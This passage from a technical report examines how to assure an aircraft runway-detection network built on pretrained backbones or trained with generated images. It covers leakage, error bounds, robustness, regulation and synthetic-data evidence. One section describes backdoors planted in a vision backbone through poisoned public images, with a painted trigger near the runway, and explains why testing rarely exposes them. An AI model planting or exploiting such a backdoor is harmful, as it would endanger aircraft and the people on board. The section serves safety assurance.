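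Dates are better evidence than searches that the runway detector's pretraining set excluded the test images. The LARD 2.0 images of Bougacha and colleagues are on the open web, so any later backbone may have learned from them. Private photographs taken from the test aircraft after the supplier froze the weights cannot have been in the pretraining set. Other images of the same airports can have been, because the web is full of cockpit videos and enthusiasts' photographs, so reserving whole airports for testing no longer guarantees that the network hasn't seen them. This biases the result only if the reserved airports are better represented online than the airports the aircraft will serve. A team that reserves three famous hubs and then sells to operators at small regional fields would have this problem.

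If the team can bound the leakage, it can correct for it with little extra testing. Suppose that at most 10% of the 60,000 test approaches were affected, and that the detector could not fail on them. The failure-free record then counts as 54,000 approaches, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 20,000 to one in 18,000. About 6,700 further approaches without a failure would restore the original bound, even if 10% of them were affected too.

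### Training and hidden backdoors

The team can log its own fine-tuning as carefully as before. For pretraining, it has at best the supplier's paper, which rarely lists the abandoned runs or the reasons for each setting. EASA also asks for evidence that training is reproducible, and for an analysis of how the result changes when the training data or the starting values change slightly. This would require training the network at least twice, which hardly anyone can afford for a network with 6.7 billion parameters.

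A partial replacement is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random heads, and then with two or three backbones. Results for medical images suggest the choice of backbone can matter a lot. *Beyond Classification* (2026) combined several pathology foundation models with standard detectors to find dividing cells in tissue images. On images from outside the training domain, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cells and false alarms, ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the combination. A safety case that specifies one backbone should therefore include the comparison used to choose it.

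A supplier, or someone who tampered with its data, can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a wrong output when a chosen trigger appears. For the runway detector, the trigger might be a pattern painted beside the threshold. DINOv3's training images came from public posts, which anyone could have contributed to, so an attacker wouldn't need access to the company. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

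Testing provides poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. If the trigger appeared by chance in one approach in a million, 60,000 test approaches would have a 94% chance of including none. But the attacker decides when the trigger appears, so its frequency in past flights can't predict its frequency in future ones. The team can verify that its copy of the weights matches the supplier's, which protects against later tampering but not against a backdoor introduced by the supplier or its data. The team can also search for triggers, though finding none is weak evidence that none exist. The small-network detector could also have a backdoor, but an attacker would have to get images past the people who took and labelled them.

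### Why a test bound does not depend on the size of the network

The zero-failure bound applies unchanged to the backbone detector. The team fixed the network before testing began, so each test is an independent trial with the same probability of failure, *p*. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests, from which the bound is derived, is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ regardless of how many parameters the network has.

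The situation changes if the same tests also help to choose the network. Suppose there are *M* candidates. Each candidate with a failure rate of at least *p* passes all *n* tests with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that any of them passes is at most *M* times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

$$M(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3 + \ln M}{n}$$

Choosing among 50 networks more than doubles the bound, from 3/*n* to 6.9/*n*. Training is also a choice, because it uses the training images to select one network from all those the parameters could represent. The head in the network of Valentin and colleagues has 1,536 parameters. If each has 16 bits, there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible heads, and ln *M* is about 17,000. A head that made no errors on 200,000 independent training images would have a bound of 8.5%, provided the backbone stayed frozen. If the team also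 trains the backbone, which has about 21 million parameters for DINOv2-S, ln *M* is about 233 million. The bound is then 1,165, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 1.

A more general theory replaces ln *M* with the VC dimension, *d*, a measure of how many different behaviours a family of networks can produce. EASA quotes this version for *G*, the gap between a network's error on its training data *D* and its error in operation:

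$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log\!\left(2|D|/d\right) + \log(1/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

Here |*D*| is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If *d* is the number of parameters, which is probably too low for a deep network, a small-network detector with three million parameters would need about 370 billion independent images to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and points applicants to bounds from a large separate test set until the theory improves. The team therefore loses no useful bound of this kind by using a pretrained backbone, because the small network had none.

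The test bound holds only if the test images played no part in producing the network, so leakage matters even when nobody on the runway team has looked at the test set.

### Robustness under changed conditions

Better performance in unfamiliar conditions is the main reason to accept a backbone of unknown origin. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that training on particular kinds of image damage doesn't protect a network against other kinds, while fine-tuning a broadly pretrained network can improve robustness substantially. Broader pretraining also seems to help. Siméoni and colleagues froze their backbones, trained a simple classifier on ordinary photographs, and tested it on unusual images. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 by 13 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places, and by 10 on a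 collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings. These are the developers' own figures, and a larger web collection is more likely to include the test images.

The gains can be small. In the pathology study, the best frozen foundation model scored 0.735 outside the training domain, compared with 0.719 for the best version of ResNet-50, an older and much smaller type of network. Within the training domain, ResNet-50 scored higher.

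Pretraining also produces features that nobody specified and that may not suit the task. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested a frozen DINOv2 with a simple head that outlines objects. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.762 on upright images to 0.456 on images rotated by 90°. It fell just as far for a version without built-in information about patch positions, so the likelier explanation is that pretraining images are mostly upright. The runway ODD allows 30° of bank at longer distances. That is much less than 90°, but given this result, a runway team would want many test approaches at the steepest permitted angles.

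Robustness to ordinary disturbances is also weak evidence of robustness to deliberate ones. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2 performed well under blur, compression, flipping and loss of colour, but failed badly against a basic adversarial attack, which searches for tiny pixel changes that spoil the output. EASA asks for test cases that cover adversarial attacks as well as bad weather, so a team needs results for both.

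In the most detailed experiment on fine-tuning, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 networks. They used seven methods to adapt a network pretrained on 14 million labelled images to six data sets. On one data set of everyday objects, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. A team that measured only ordinary accuracy would keep training well past the most robust point.

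Li and colleagues offer a simple model of the cause. Suppose a classifier averages *N* features, each with a mean of +η in one class and −η in the other, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to 1/√*N*, so the classifier is right 99% of the time once η√*N* reaches 2.33. With a million features, η can be as small as 0.0023. An attacker can reverse the average by shifting every feature by 2η, and each shift is too small to notice against the noise. Fine-tuning more parameters lets the network use more of these weak features.

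Robustness to natural change, by contrast, tracked ordinary accuracy and did not decline late in training. Li and colleagues measured it by training on images of one style, such as photographs, and testing on others, such as sketches. This is encouraging for a landing system, where haze is more common than attackers, but other results conflict with it. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) cites several findings that fine-tuned models do worse after conditions change. One remedy is to average the original and fine-tuned weights.

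The amount of task data may explain part of the disagreement. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapted DINOv3 to find manipulated areas in photographs, either by updating all parameters (full fine-tuning) or by using LoRA, which restricts the updates to a few directions. With plentiful training data, full fine-tuning was only 2.1 points behind LoRA. With scarce data, its performance collapsed, while LoRA scored 0.641 on an unfamiliar test set, compared with 0.327 for the best earlier method.

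*FisherTune* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers driving scenes, which are closer to runways. Networks adapted on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto and tested on real street scenes from Cityscapes scored 63.7 with full fine-tuning, 63.3 with a frozen backbone, and 66.4 with small trainable adapters between frozen layers. In the paper's other experiments on DINOv2, updating only certain layers sometimes worked better than updating everything, which suggests why the adapters did best. The runway team has 200,000 photographs, but they show a limited number of airports, so it would be sensible to compare all three approaches.

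None of these experiments gives a failure rate near one in 20,000, and few measure position to the pixel. They help a team choose a backbone and a training method, and they show which weaknesses to test for. A useful way to test the effect of weather is to train only on clear daytime scenes and test on fog, rain, snow and night, as *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) proposes for driving. If the backbone is pretrained, its pretraining images probably included plenty of fog, so a good result shows that the detector works in fog but not that it would work in a condition missing from both the pretraining and training data.

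### Deployment and compression

Tests on the flight computer, in simulation and in the air remain valid for the backbone detector, but compression matters more. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest DINOv3 network takes up 13.4 gigabytes and DINOv2-S about 42 megabytes. Teams shrink such networks by quantisation, which stores parameters less precisely, or pruning, which removes some of them.

Compressing a network can change its behaviour on rare inputs even if its average score stays the same. Wu and colleagues warn that aggressive compression can reduce robustness and make a network more vulnerable to attacks that flip individual bits in memory. EASA therefore requires applicants to assess, as part of the learning process, any change that affects behaviour, so that the final test covers it. Applicants must also verify that later conversion steps preserve the network's properties within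 stated tolerances. EASA adds that graphics processors, which are commonly used for large networks, will need separate guidance.

Comparing the original and compressed versions requires no labels. The team can run both on ordinary flight recordings and count how often their corners differ by more than half a pixel. If this never happens on 300,000 independent images, the 95% upper bound on the rate of larger differences is one in 100,000. The original would then have to meet a limit of 1.5 pixels to leave room for the half-pixel difference. The comparison tests only whether the two versions agree, so it does not detect faults that the compressed version inherits from the original.

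### Four ways to use a pretrained model

A team can choose how much of the lost evidence it has to replace, because the form of use determines what it controls.

| Form of use | What the team produces | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, trained head | A small head | Full training record for the head; the backbone is the one that others have studied | Why the features are as they are |
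| Full fine-tuning | New values for every parameter | Full record of the fine-tuning | The origin of the starting values; whether published results for the backbone still apply |
| Distillation | A new small network | Every image the small network learned from | Why the large model gave the answers it did |
| Prompting | An instruction and perhaps some examples | The prompt, and a log of the prompts it tried | Nearly everything about the model, sometimes including the weights |

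When a team keeps a pretrained backbone frozen, the backbone's published weaknesses apply directly. If another group finds that DINOv2 fails on rotated images, a team using frozen DINOv2 knows that its own backbone has the same features. Full fine-tuning changes the features, so the team has to repeat the experiment to see whether the weakness remains.

In **distillation**, a large "teacher" model supplies the targets for a small "student". Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, describe several versions. The student can learn to reproduce the teacher's answers, or its internal features, by minimising

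$$L = \lVert f_{\text{teacher}}(x) - f_{\text{student}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Having the student copy the teacher's answers rather than its feature values leaves more usable evidence for assurance. A person can check whether the teacher put a runway corner in the right place, but nobody can tell whether a list of 384 feature values is correct. The student is also small enough to run on board without heavy compression, and the teacher stays on the ground.

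The student can inherit the teacher's weaknesses. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used the foundation model SAM3 to label driving images, then trained a small YOLOv8 detector on the labels. The detector's outputs came to resemble SAM3's more than its own earlier ones. It improved most on residential streets in direct sunlight, but all the models, including SAM3, did worst on unlit motorways. Leakage can also return. *Knowledge Transfer from Vision Foundation Models for Efficient Training* (2023) drew the student's images from a web collection, which the team first had to search for copies of the test images.

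**Prompting** is the usual way to build the assistant that summarises notices to pilots. Its developers control very little, but they can easily record what they do control. If they tried 50 prompts on the same notices and kept the best, they can either apply the formula with *M* = 50 or test the chosen prompt on fresh notices. The fresh notices should have been issued after the model was trained, because older ones may be in the pretraining text. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the developers also need a way to check whether it has changed since the test.

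### Is a backbone like any other bought-in part?

Engineers have long built critical systems from parts they did not make, and three industries have rules for using software that someone else made. The rules differ mainly in what the buyer is expected to know.

In aviation, DO-178C allows commercial off-the-shelf software but holds it to the same objectives as software written for the aircraft. The applicant must fill any gaps in the supplier's records. EASA takes a similar approach to finished third-party models. The applicant may rely on the supplier's documentation for objectives such as those on training results and the stability of the learning algorithm, but must meet them itself if the documentation falls short. The applicant still runs its own tests on its own data.

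Transfer learning gets less relief, because Issue 02 applies all its learning objectives to it, and all its data objectives except possibly one on feature design. These objectives seem to cover only the applicant's own training run, which would leave out the pretraining that gave the network most of its abilities. If they do cover pretraining, an applicant using a public backbone is unlikely to meet them. EASA also treats transfer learning as supervised learning, and for now restricts unsupervised learning to level D. DINO backbones learn without labels, and the transfer-learning rules don't mention self-supervised pretraining, so an applicant aiming for level C would have to settle with the agency whether it can use one. These rules may change, since EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August 2026.

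Medical device rules come closer to the situation of a backbone user. The software standard IEC 62304 has a category called SOUP (software of unknown provenance) for items that were generally available or lack adequate development records. The manufacturer states what it needs from the item, records the exact version, reviews the published list of known faults and controls the remaining risk elsewhere in the device. A team can do most of this for DINOv2, but it has no list of known faults to review. Suppliers of ordinary software publish reports of specific errors, and users can check whether each one affects them. Backbone users have only research papers, each about one weakness, and no rule for deciding what counts as a fault in a feature.

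In ISO 26262, a car industry standard, a safety element out of context is a part that a supplier develops before knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier writes down the requirements and surroundings it assumes, and the car maker later checks that they hold. Zheng and colleagues similarly want assurance cases for foundation models to state the assumptions under which the evidence for each safety claim is valid. Public backbones don't qualify as safety elements out of context because their suppliers made no assumptions about cameras, runways or tolerable errors.

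All three sets of rules assume that someone can specify what the component should do. An operating system function that opens a file, for example, has a description that a tester can check its behavior against. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) raises the related problem that limited transparency hinders auditing and traceability. Fine-tuning further weakens the analogy between a pretrained model and a conventional component, because a buyer who changes every parameter can no longer rely on anyone's experience with the original.

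A supplier could still build a backbone as a safety element out of context. The supplier would need to state the camera types, lighting and image resolution it had assumed, publish searchable pretraining data, freeze each version and report the failures that customers found. The runway team could then check those assumptions against its own ODD, and would have something close to a list of known faults.

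## Can data made by generative models count as evidence?

The generated-data detector differs from the small-network detector only in that an image generator supplied some of its training or test pictures. Such pictures are synthetic data, meaning inputs, labels or scenarios that come from a simulator or a generative model instead of a recording. A simulator computes a picture from a three-dimensional model of the airport, which an engineer can open and correct. A generative model produces pictures from patterns learned from examples, and it contains no list of runway coordinates.

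How far such data count as evidence depends on how much the safety argument relies on the generator. It relies little on the generator if the team only adds generated pictures to the training data, because the detector must still pass tests on real photographs. It relies more on generation if a model labels real photographs, since wrong labels can distort both training and testing. A team that searches generated scenes for failures relies on the generator to produce situations nobody thought of. The argument relies most on the generator when the team estimates the detector's failure rate from generated approaches, because the estimate then depends on how well those approaches represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

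### How generators make pictures, and where they go wrong

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, describe the version common in driving research. An encoder compresses each training picture into a smaller set of numbers, *z*₀. Training then mixes *z*₀ with random noise ε, in amounts that grow with the step number *t*:

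$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The factor ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture gradually disappears. A network ε_θ learns to predict the noise from the mixture and a condition *c*, such as a caption, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes some of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the result. With an add-on called ControlNet, the condition can be a map or an outline as well as text.

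Driving world models make video in much the same way, often for several cameras at once. They are typically conditioned on a road layout seen from above, with a three-dimensional box for each vehicle. The boxes are set before the video is generated and also serve as its labels. For the runway detector, the condition would be four corner positions and a description such as "wet runway, low sun".

This procedure can lead to wrong geometry in generated pictures because the training loss is an average over the whole picture, and the runway corners are a tiny part of it. Four patches of 5 × 5 pixels make up about 0.01% of a picture 1,024 pixels square. A generator can therefore reach a low loss and still place the runway edges a few pixels off.

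If the generator puts a corner three pixels to the left of the requested position, the label still gives the requested position, so a detector that finds the visible corner exactly will count as wrong. Zeng and colleagues note that layouts and text give limited control over an object's pose and appearance. Their system, Dream4Drive, instead conditions on dense maps of depth, surface direction and edges.

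Rare cases tend to go missing for a similar reason. Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra (2026) explain in *TailBooster* that the usual training objectives, including the one for diffusion models, favour regions where data are plentiful. If 20 of 200,000 photographs show low sun on a wet runway, they contribute 0.01% of the loss. Prompting for that condition doesn't solve the problem, because a prompt adds nothing to what the generator learned. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites one study in which generated scenarios clustered in some areas and left others sparse, and another in which some pedestrians crossing from the left moved erratically.

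A generator also inherits the bias of its training data, and the runway team may be no more able to inspect it than a backbone's pretraining data. If most of the runway pictures in that data show large airports in good weather, the generator's pictures of small, wet airfields may look like large, dry ones with shiny surfaces.

### Simulated runways as a baseline

LARD and LARD 2.0 are a useful baseline because no generative model made their pictures. The first edition of *LARD* relied mainly on Google Earth and contained only 103 real photographs, because people had to label them by hand. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) compares a rendered picture with one from a real flight and finds the runway's surroundings very similar, but visual similarity is weak support for a two-pixel requirement.

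Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates appear in slightly different places in different image sources, and that a public database of runway corners is usually a few metres off. Their images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, which corresponds to a focal length of 887 pixels. A corner misplaced sideways by *d* metres and seen from *R* metres away is therefore off by about 887*d*/*R* pixels. A 3-metre error shifts the corner by 0.4 pixels at 6,000 metres but by 2.7 pixels at 1,000 metres, which is more than the runway detector's whole tolerance.

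To correct the coordinates, they placed a virtual camera above each runway threshold and trained a small detector on 500 hand-labelled views to find the painted markings. They then calculated the corner positions and built a separate database for each image source. Correcting a runway's coordinates once fixes every picture of it from that source. A generative model may misplace a corner by a different amount in each picture, and it has no database to correct.

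Simulated pictures can be very effective for training. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained the same type of detector on 1,000 real daytime photographs, on 10,000 pictures from the simulator X-Plane, half of them at night, or on both. They tested it on 200 real photographs by day and 200 by night, from eight airports that appeared in no training set. The scores are average precision, out of 100:

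| Training data | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real daytime photographs | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Training on simulated night images nearly tripled the detectors' score at night, although none had trained on real images of runways at night. This result is convincing because the test photographs were real. But the night score of 43 is still far below the daytime score, and eight airports are too few to support a claim about rare failures. All the detectors also started from a network pretrained on real everyday photographs, which may have helped the version trained only on simulated images.

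Models trained on synthetic images can lose performance on real ones, a problem researchers call the synthetic-to-real gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in object appearance, environment, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition. The gap was large in *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026), where a detector trained on the driving simulator CARLA reached a mean overlap of 0.538 with the true boxes in real images. A version pretrained on ordinary photographs reached 0.799. Further training on 500 real images raised the CARLA detector's overlap to 0.888, but the comparison included no detector trained on those 500 images without CARLA, so the simulator's contribution is unclear.

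### Adding generated pictures to the training data

The zero-failure bound holds regardless of how the team trained its network, so training on generated pictures does not invalidate the final test. The team needs new evidence for its claims about the training data, such as the accuracy that AMLAS requires. It should also check that the generated pictures improve the network's performance.

Some early successes came from an unfair comparison. Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually trained a driving detector on generated video and then on real video, and compared it with one that had only the real training, and so half as much training in total. On the driving data set nuScenes, detectors trained on real data alone reached a mean average precision of 34.5 after the usual training and 38.4 after twice as much. With the doubled training, detectors that also used data from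 one of five earlier generators reached between 35.4 and 38.1, so none beat real data alone.

Dream4Drive did slightly better by inserting new objects into recorded video. Adding 420 of its samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 after the usual training, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 after the doubled training. The 0.3 gain could be chance variation between training runs. *Genesis* (2025), which generates both camera and lidar data, reports a gain of 0.91, from 66.87 to 67.78.

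*BodyBridge* (2026), which makes simulated road users look more realistic, deals with chance variation by repeating the training. For each of five ways *m* of generating pictures, it uses six random seeds *s* and compares each detector with a real-only detector that has the same seed:

$$\Delta AP_{m,s} = AP_{m,s} - AP_{\text{real},s}$$

The number of added pictures, the chosen frames and the labelled boxes stay the same, so differences in the average gain reflect the pictures themselves. A runway team could use this design to decide whether its 40,000 generated pictures are worth keeping.

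Gains can be much larger when the real training data come from a different site from the one where the system will be used. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) describes a landmine detector for a site in the United States, where the only labelled photographs available were from Italy. The developers built three-dimensional vegetation scenes from a few unlabelled photographs of the American site, rendered 1,000 pictures, and used a diffusion model to make them more realistic while preserving the labels. A detector trained on these pictures had a mean F1 score of 0.584 on real images, compared with 0.393 for one trained on 22,756 real Italian frames. A detector trained on the renders without the diffusion step scored only 0.194. The comparison with the Italian frames somewhat favours the generated data, since only that detector benefited from photographs of the test site, but a runway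 team might prepare for a new region in the same way.

### Flight records from SynthAIr

SynthAIr, a European research project that ran from 2023 to 2026, applied generative models to air traffic data. *How we trained aviation AI on data that never existed* (Ruocco, Ragosta and Spitieris, 2026) explains that the project did this because airlines guard their schedules and rare events such as diversions leave few records. SynthAIr's *Public Deliverables* describe nine generators and six uses.

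The main experiment in *Pre-Tactical Flight-Delay and Turnaround Forecasting with Synthetic Aviation Data* (Murad and Ruocco, 2025) trained prediction models on generated flights and tested them on real ones. Four generators learned from 80% of a set of 1.74 million European flights from 2019. Five types of prediction model then learned from each generator's output to forecast departure delays, arrival delays and time on the ground. On the remaining real flights, models trained with the best generator performed 94–97% as well as models trained on real data. They also relied on nearly the same predictors as those models, with a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a simpler generator.

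This is good evidence that generated records can replace confidential ones for forecasting delays, although even with real data the models explained at most 44% of the variation. The evidence is much weaker for safety, because a few badly generated extreme flights barely affect an average score. *Synthetic Flight Data Generation Using Generative Models* (2026) checks similarity, fidelity, diversity and usefulness, and also finds accuracy close to that of real data. However, Aly and colleagues note that its data contained only normal operations.

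TailBooster attempts to supply the missing extreme values in generated flight data. It trains one generator on all flights and separate ones on those with extreme values, then discards generated records that look impossible, such as a short flight time over a long distance. Compared with ordinary generated data, this reduced the average error by 47–49% for extreme flight times and by 29–57% for extreme arrival delays. The filter learned from past flights which records are possible, so it might also reject a possible combination of values that had never occurred before.

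SynthAIr also generated landing paths, which are closer to the runway problem. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) compares four families of generators. Ruocco and colleagues report that a generator pretrained on Zurich landings needed only about a week of Dublin data to outperform one trained from scratch on the full Dublin set. A runway team could use such paths to choose camera positions for simulated approaches. But the project reached only the lowest level of technical readiness, and Ruocco and colleagues list aircraft performance limits, weather and rare events as unsolved. Some of the generated paths may be impossible for any aircraft to fly.

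### Labelling real data automatically

Software used the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway to compute labels for the real photographs used by Chigot and colleagues. They warn that miscalibration and clouds can make such labels wrong. A pretrained model can instead label the picture directly, as SAM3 did for driving images. A language model that grades another model's summaries is also an automatic labeller.

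Training can tolerate some wrong labels if the final test uses better ones. Errors in the test labels are more serious, especially if the labelling model and the detector make the same mistake, for example about a displaced threshold.

Spot checks can't rule out labelling errors that hide detector failures at the required level. Suppose a person inspects 3,000 automatic labels, one from each of 3,000 approaches, and finds no errors. The 95% upper bound on the labelling error rate is then one in 1,000. In the worst case, every one of those errors hides a detector failure, so the failure rate could be 20 times the limit of one in 20,000.

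Sending every disagreement between the detector and the labelling model to a person would miss the dangerous cases, where both agree and are wrong. A labelling method that uses a different source of information is more useful. A shadow across the threshold may mislead two networks that see the same photograph, but it doesn't affect a GPS position. The team would still have to show that the GPS position and the runway database are accurate enough to place labels to within two pixels.

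### Searching for failures

A team can confirm a failure found in a generated scene by recreating the scene in the real world. Suppose the detector misses a generated runway with low sun on wet asphalt. The team can fly to a wet runway shortly after sunrise and photograph it from the same direction. If the detector misses the real runway too, the fault is real, however unrealistic the generated picture was. If the detector finds the real runway, the generated picture may have been wrong, or the flight may not have reproduced the conditions closely enough.

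When the detector passes, there is nothing comparable to confirm. Suppose the generator never produces a condition that occurs on 1% of real approaches, and the detector fails on 1% of those approaches. The real failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, twice the limit, but the detector could pass on any number of generated approaches without revealing these failures.

A good search uses its few expensive tests where failures are most likely. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines a few runs of the system under test with many runs of a cheap substitute. For each candidate scenario, it uses results from similar scenarios to estimate whether the average failure score exceeds a chosen threshold. For the runway detector, the cheap substitute could be a run on generated pictures, and the expensive test could be a flight.

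As with any deliberately difficult test set, the share of failures in such a search is not the detector's failure rate. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because either the detector is good or the generator can't produce the inputs that would defeat it.

### One generator for both training and testing

Testing becomes circular when the same generator makes both the training and the test pictures. Suppose the generator makes reflections on wet runways too faint. A runway detector trained on its pictures passes the generated test, but it may miss a real runway when the reflections are bright. More pictures from the same generator will not reveal this problem, because they will contain the same faint reflections.

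LARD 2.0 gives a measured example of this problem in the detector that did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on the other four sources. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors: five on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. The detector trained on all five had the best average score, and those trained on four came fairly close. Testing on a source that was absent from training is therefore a better check than testing on more pictures from the training sources, though the check is weaker if the absent source is similar to one used in training. The detectors trained on ArcGIS and on Bing Maps did reasonably well on each other's pictures, probably because both sources lay flat satellite images over the terrain.

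Generators from different companies may be less independent than they seem, because they may have learned from the same images from the web. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different providers. Errors may be less correlated between image generators, but a safety case can't assume this.

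The team also has to keep the airports reserved for verification out of the generator's training data. If the team fine-tunes the generator on all its flight photographs, the generator can reproduce those airports in the detector's training pictures. The final test would then contain airports the detector had in effect already seen.

### How different can the failure rates be?

To use a generated failure rate as evidence, the team needs to know how far it can differ from the real one. Let *P* be the distribution of real approaches and *Q* that of generated ones, where an approach includes both the pictures and the correct corner positions. If *A* is the set of approaches on which the detector fails, the real failure rate is *P*(*A*) and the generated one is *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set under *P* and *Q*. Since *A* is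 one such set,

$$|P(A)-Q(A)| \;\le\; \sup_B |P(B)-Q(B)| \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Suppose the detector handles a million independent generated approaches without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate for generated approaches is then three in a million. But if the distance between the generated and real distributions is 1%, its real failure rate could still be slightly above 1%, about 200 times the limit of one in 20,000. Testing another million generated approaches would barely lower that figure. To support the limit, the distance would have to be at most 0.0047%.

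Nobody has a practical way to demonstrate such a small distance for pictures. Given equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best possible classifier tells them apart with an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. At a distance of 0.0047%, that is about 50.002%, and it would take more than a billion examples to distinguish this from guessing. Testing with a classifier can only show that the distance is at least a certain size, so a classifier's failure doesn't prove that the distance is small. *Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications* (2026) acknowledges that a more powerful classifier might detect differences that the one used in its validation missed.

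The bound is also a worst case. A camera's noise pattern might make real pictures easy to tell from generated ones, and so bring the distance close to 100%, without affecting the detector. When the distance is large, the generated failure rate may therefore still be right, but the bound can't confirm it.

Test scores can vary widely with the generator. *Genesis* reports scores for a road-mapping task on videos that several generators made from the conditions of the same validation set, and the mean overlap ranged from 18.27 to 38.01. A test on generated scenes measures both the generator and the perception model, and a low score doesn't show which of them is at fault.

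Image-quality scores don't solve the problem. The best known, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), passes real and generated pictures through an image network and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

Two very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Suppose the only feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in real pictures. In generated pictures, it is 0 half the time, and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so FID is zero, although they have no value in common. A detector that fails only when the feature is −1 or 1 would pass every test on generated pictures but fail on every real picture.

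A more realistic problem is that the generator leaves out a rare condition. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the missing condition shifts the feature by 10 on one approach in 10,000. The resulting FID is only about 0.00003. If the detector always fails in that condition, its real failure rate is twice the limit. SynthAIr's flight paths could therefore still have serious errors in rare cases, despite the 274-fold improvement in FID that Ruocco and colleagues report.

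### Pairing real and generated cases

Generated tests can make a small real sample more informative if the team runs both on matched cases. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use *n* pairs, each with a real result *F* and a synthetic result *G* for the same situation, and *k* further synthetic results *G*′. They estimate the real average as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

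The pairs correct for systematic error in the synthetic results, and the extra cases reduce the random error. With the best choice of β, and a correlation *r* between *F* and *G*, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right)$$

As *k* grows, this approaches (1 − *r*²)Var(*F*)/*n*, so the *n* pairs give the same precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) real tests. At a correlation of 0.9, 500 pairs are equivalent to about 2,630 real tests. At 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 667, a gain that may not justify the work of building the matched cases. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to robots.

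Luo and colleagues tested their estimator on recorded drives paired with simulator reconstructions of the same scenes. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations of intersections, it reduced the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with real driving alone would have required 807 cases. But for a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%.

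For the runway detector, the team could give the generator the position, time and weather of each recorded approach and have it generate a matching one. Any extra generated approaches would need the same mix of conditions as real flights. If low sun occurred on 5% of the real approaches but only 1% of the extra ones, the estimate would be biased, and comparing the recorded approaches with their generated matches wouldn't correct it.

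The method is least helpful for rare failures. If the detector fails on one approach in 20,000, there is a 97.5% chance that 500 real approaches include no failure, in which case the team can't estimate how well real and generated failures correlate. Even 2,630 real approaches without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in 880. The team could apply the estimator to the average corner error, which varies from one approach to the next, but that would reveal little about the largest errors. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only averages and leave rare extremes to future work.

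### The generator as an engineering tool

Aviation already has a process, called tool qualification, for showing that a tool is reliable enough for the work it replaces. As Tan explains, the standard DO-330 sets the required level of qualification according to the tool's possible impact on development and the level of the software it supports.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) extended this reasoning to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA expects qualification at a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't discuss image generators, so applying its position to them takes some interpretation:

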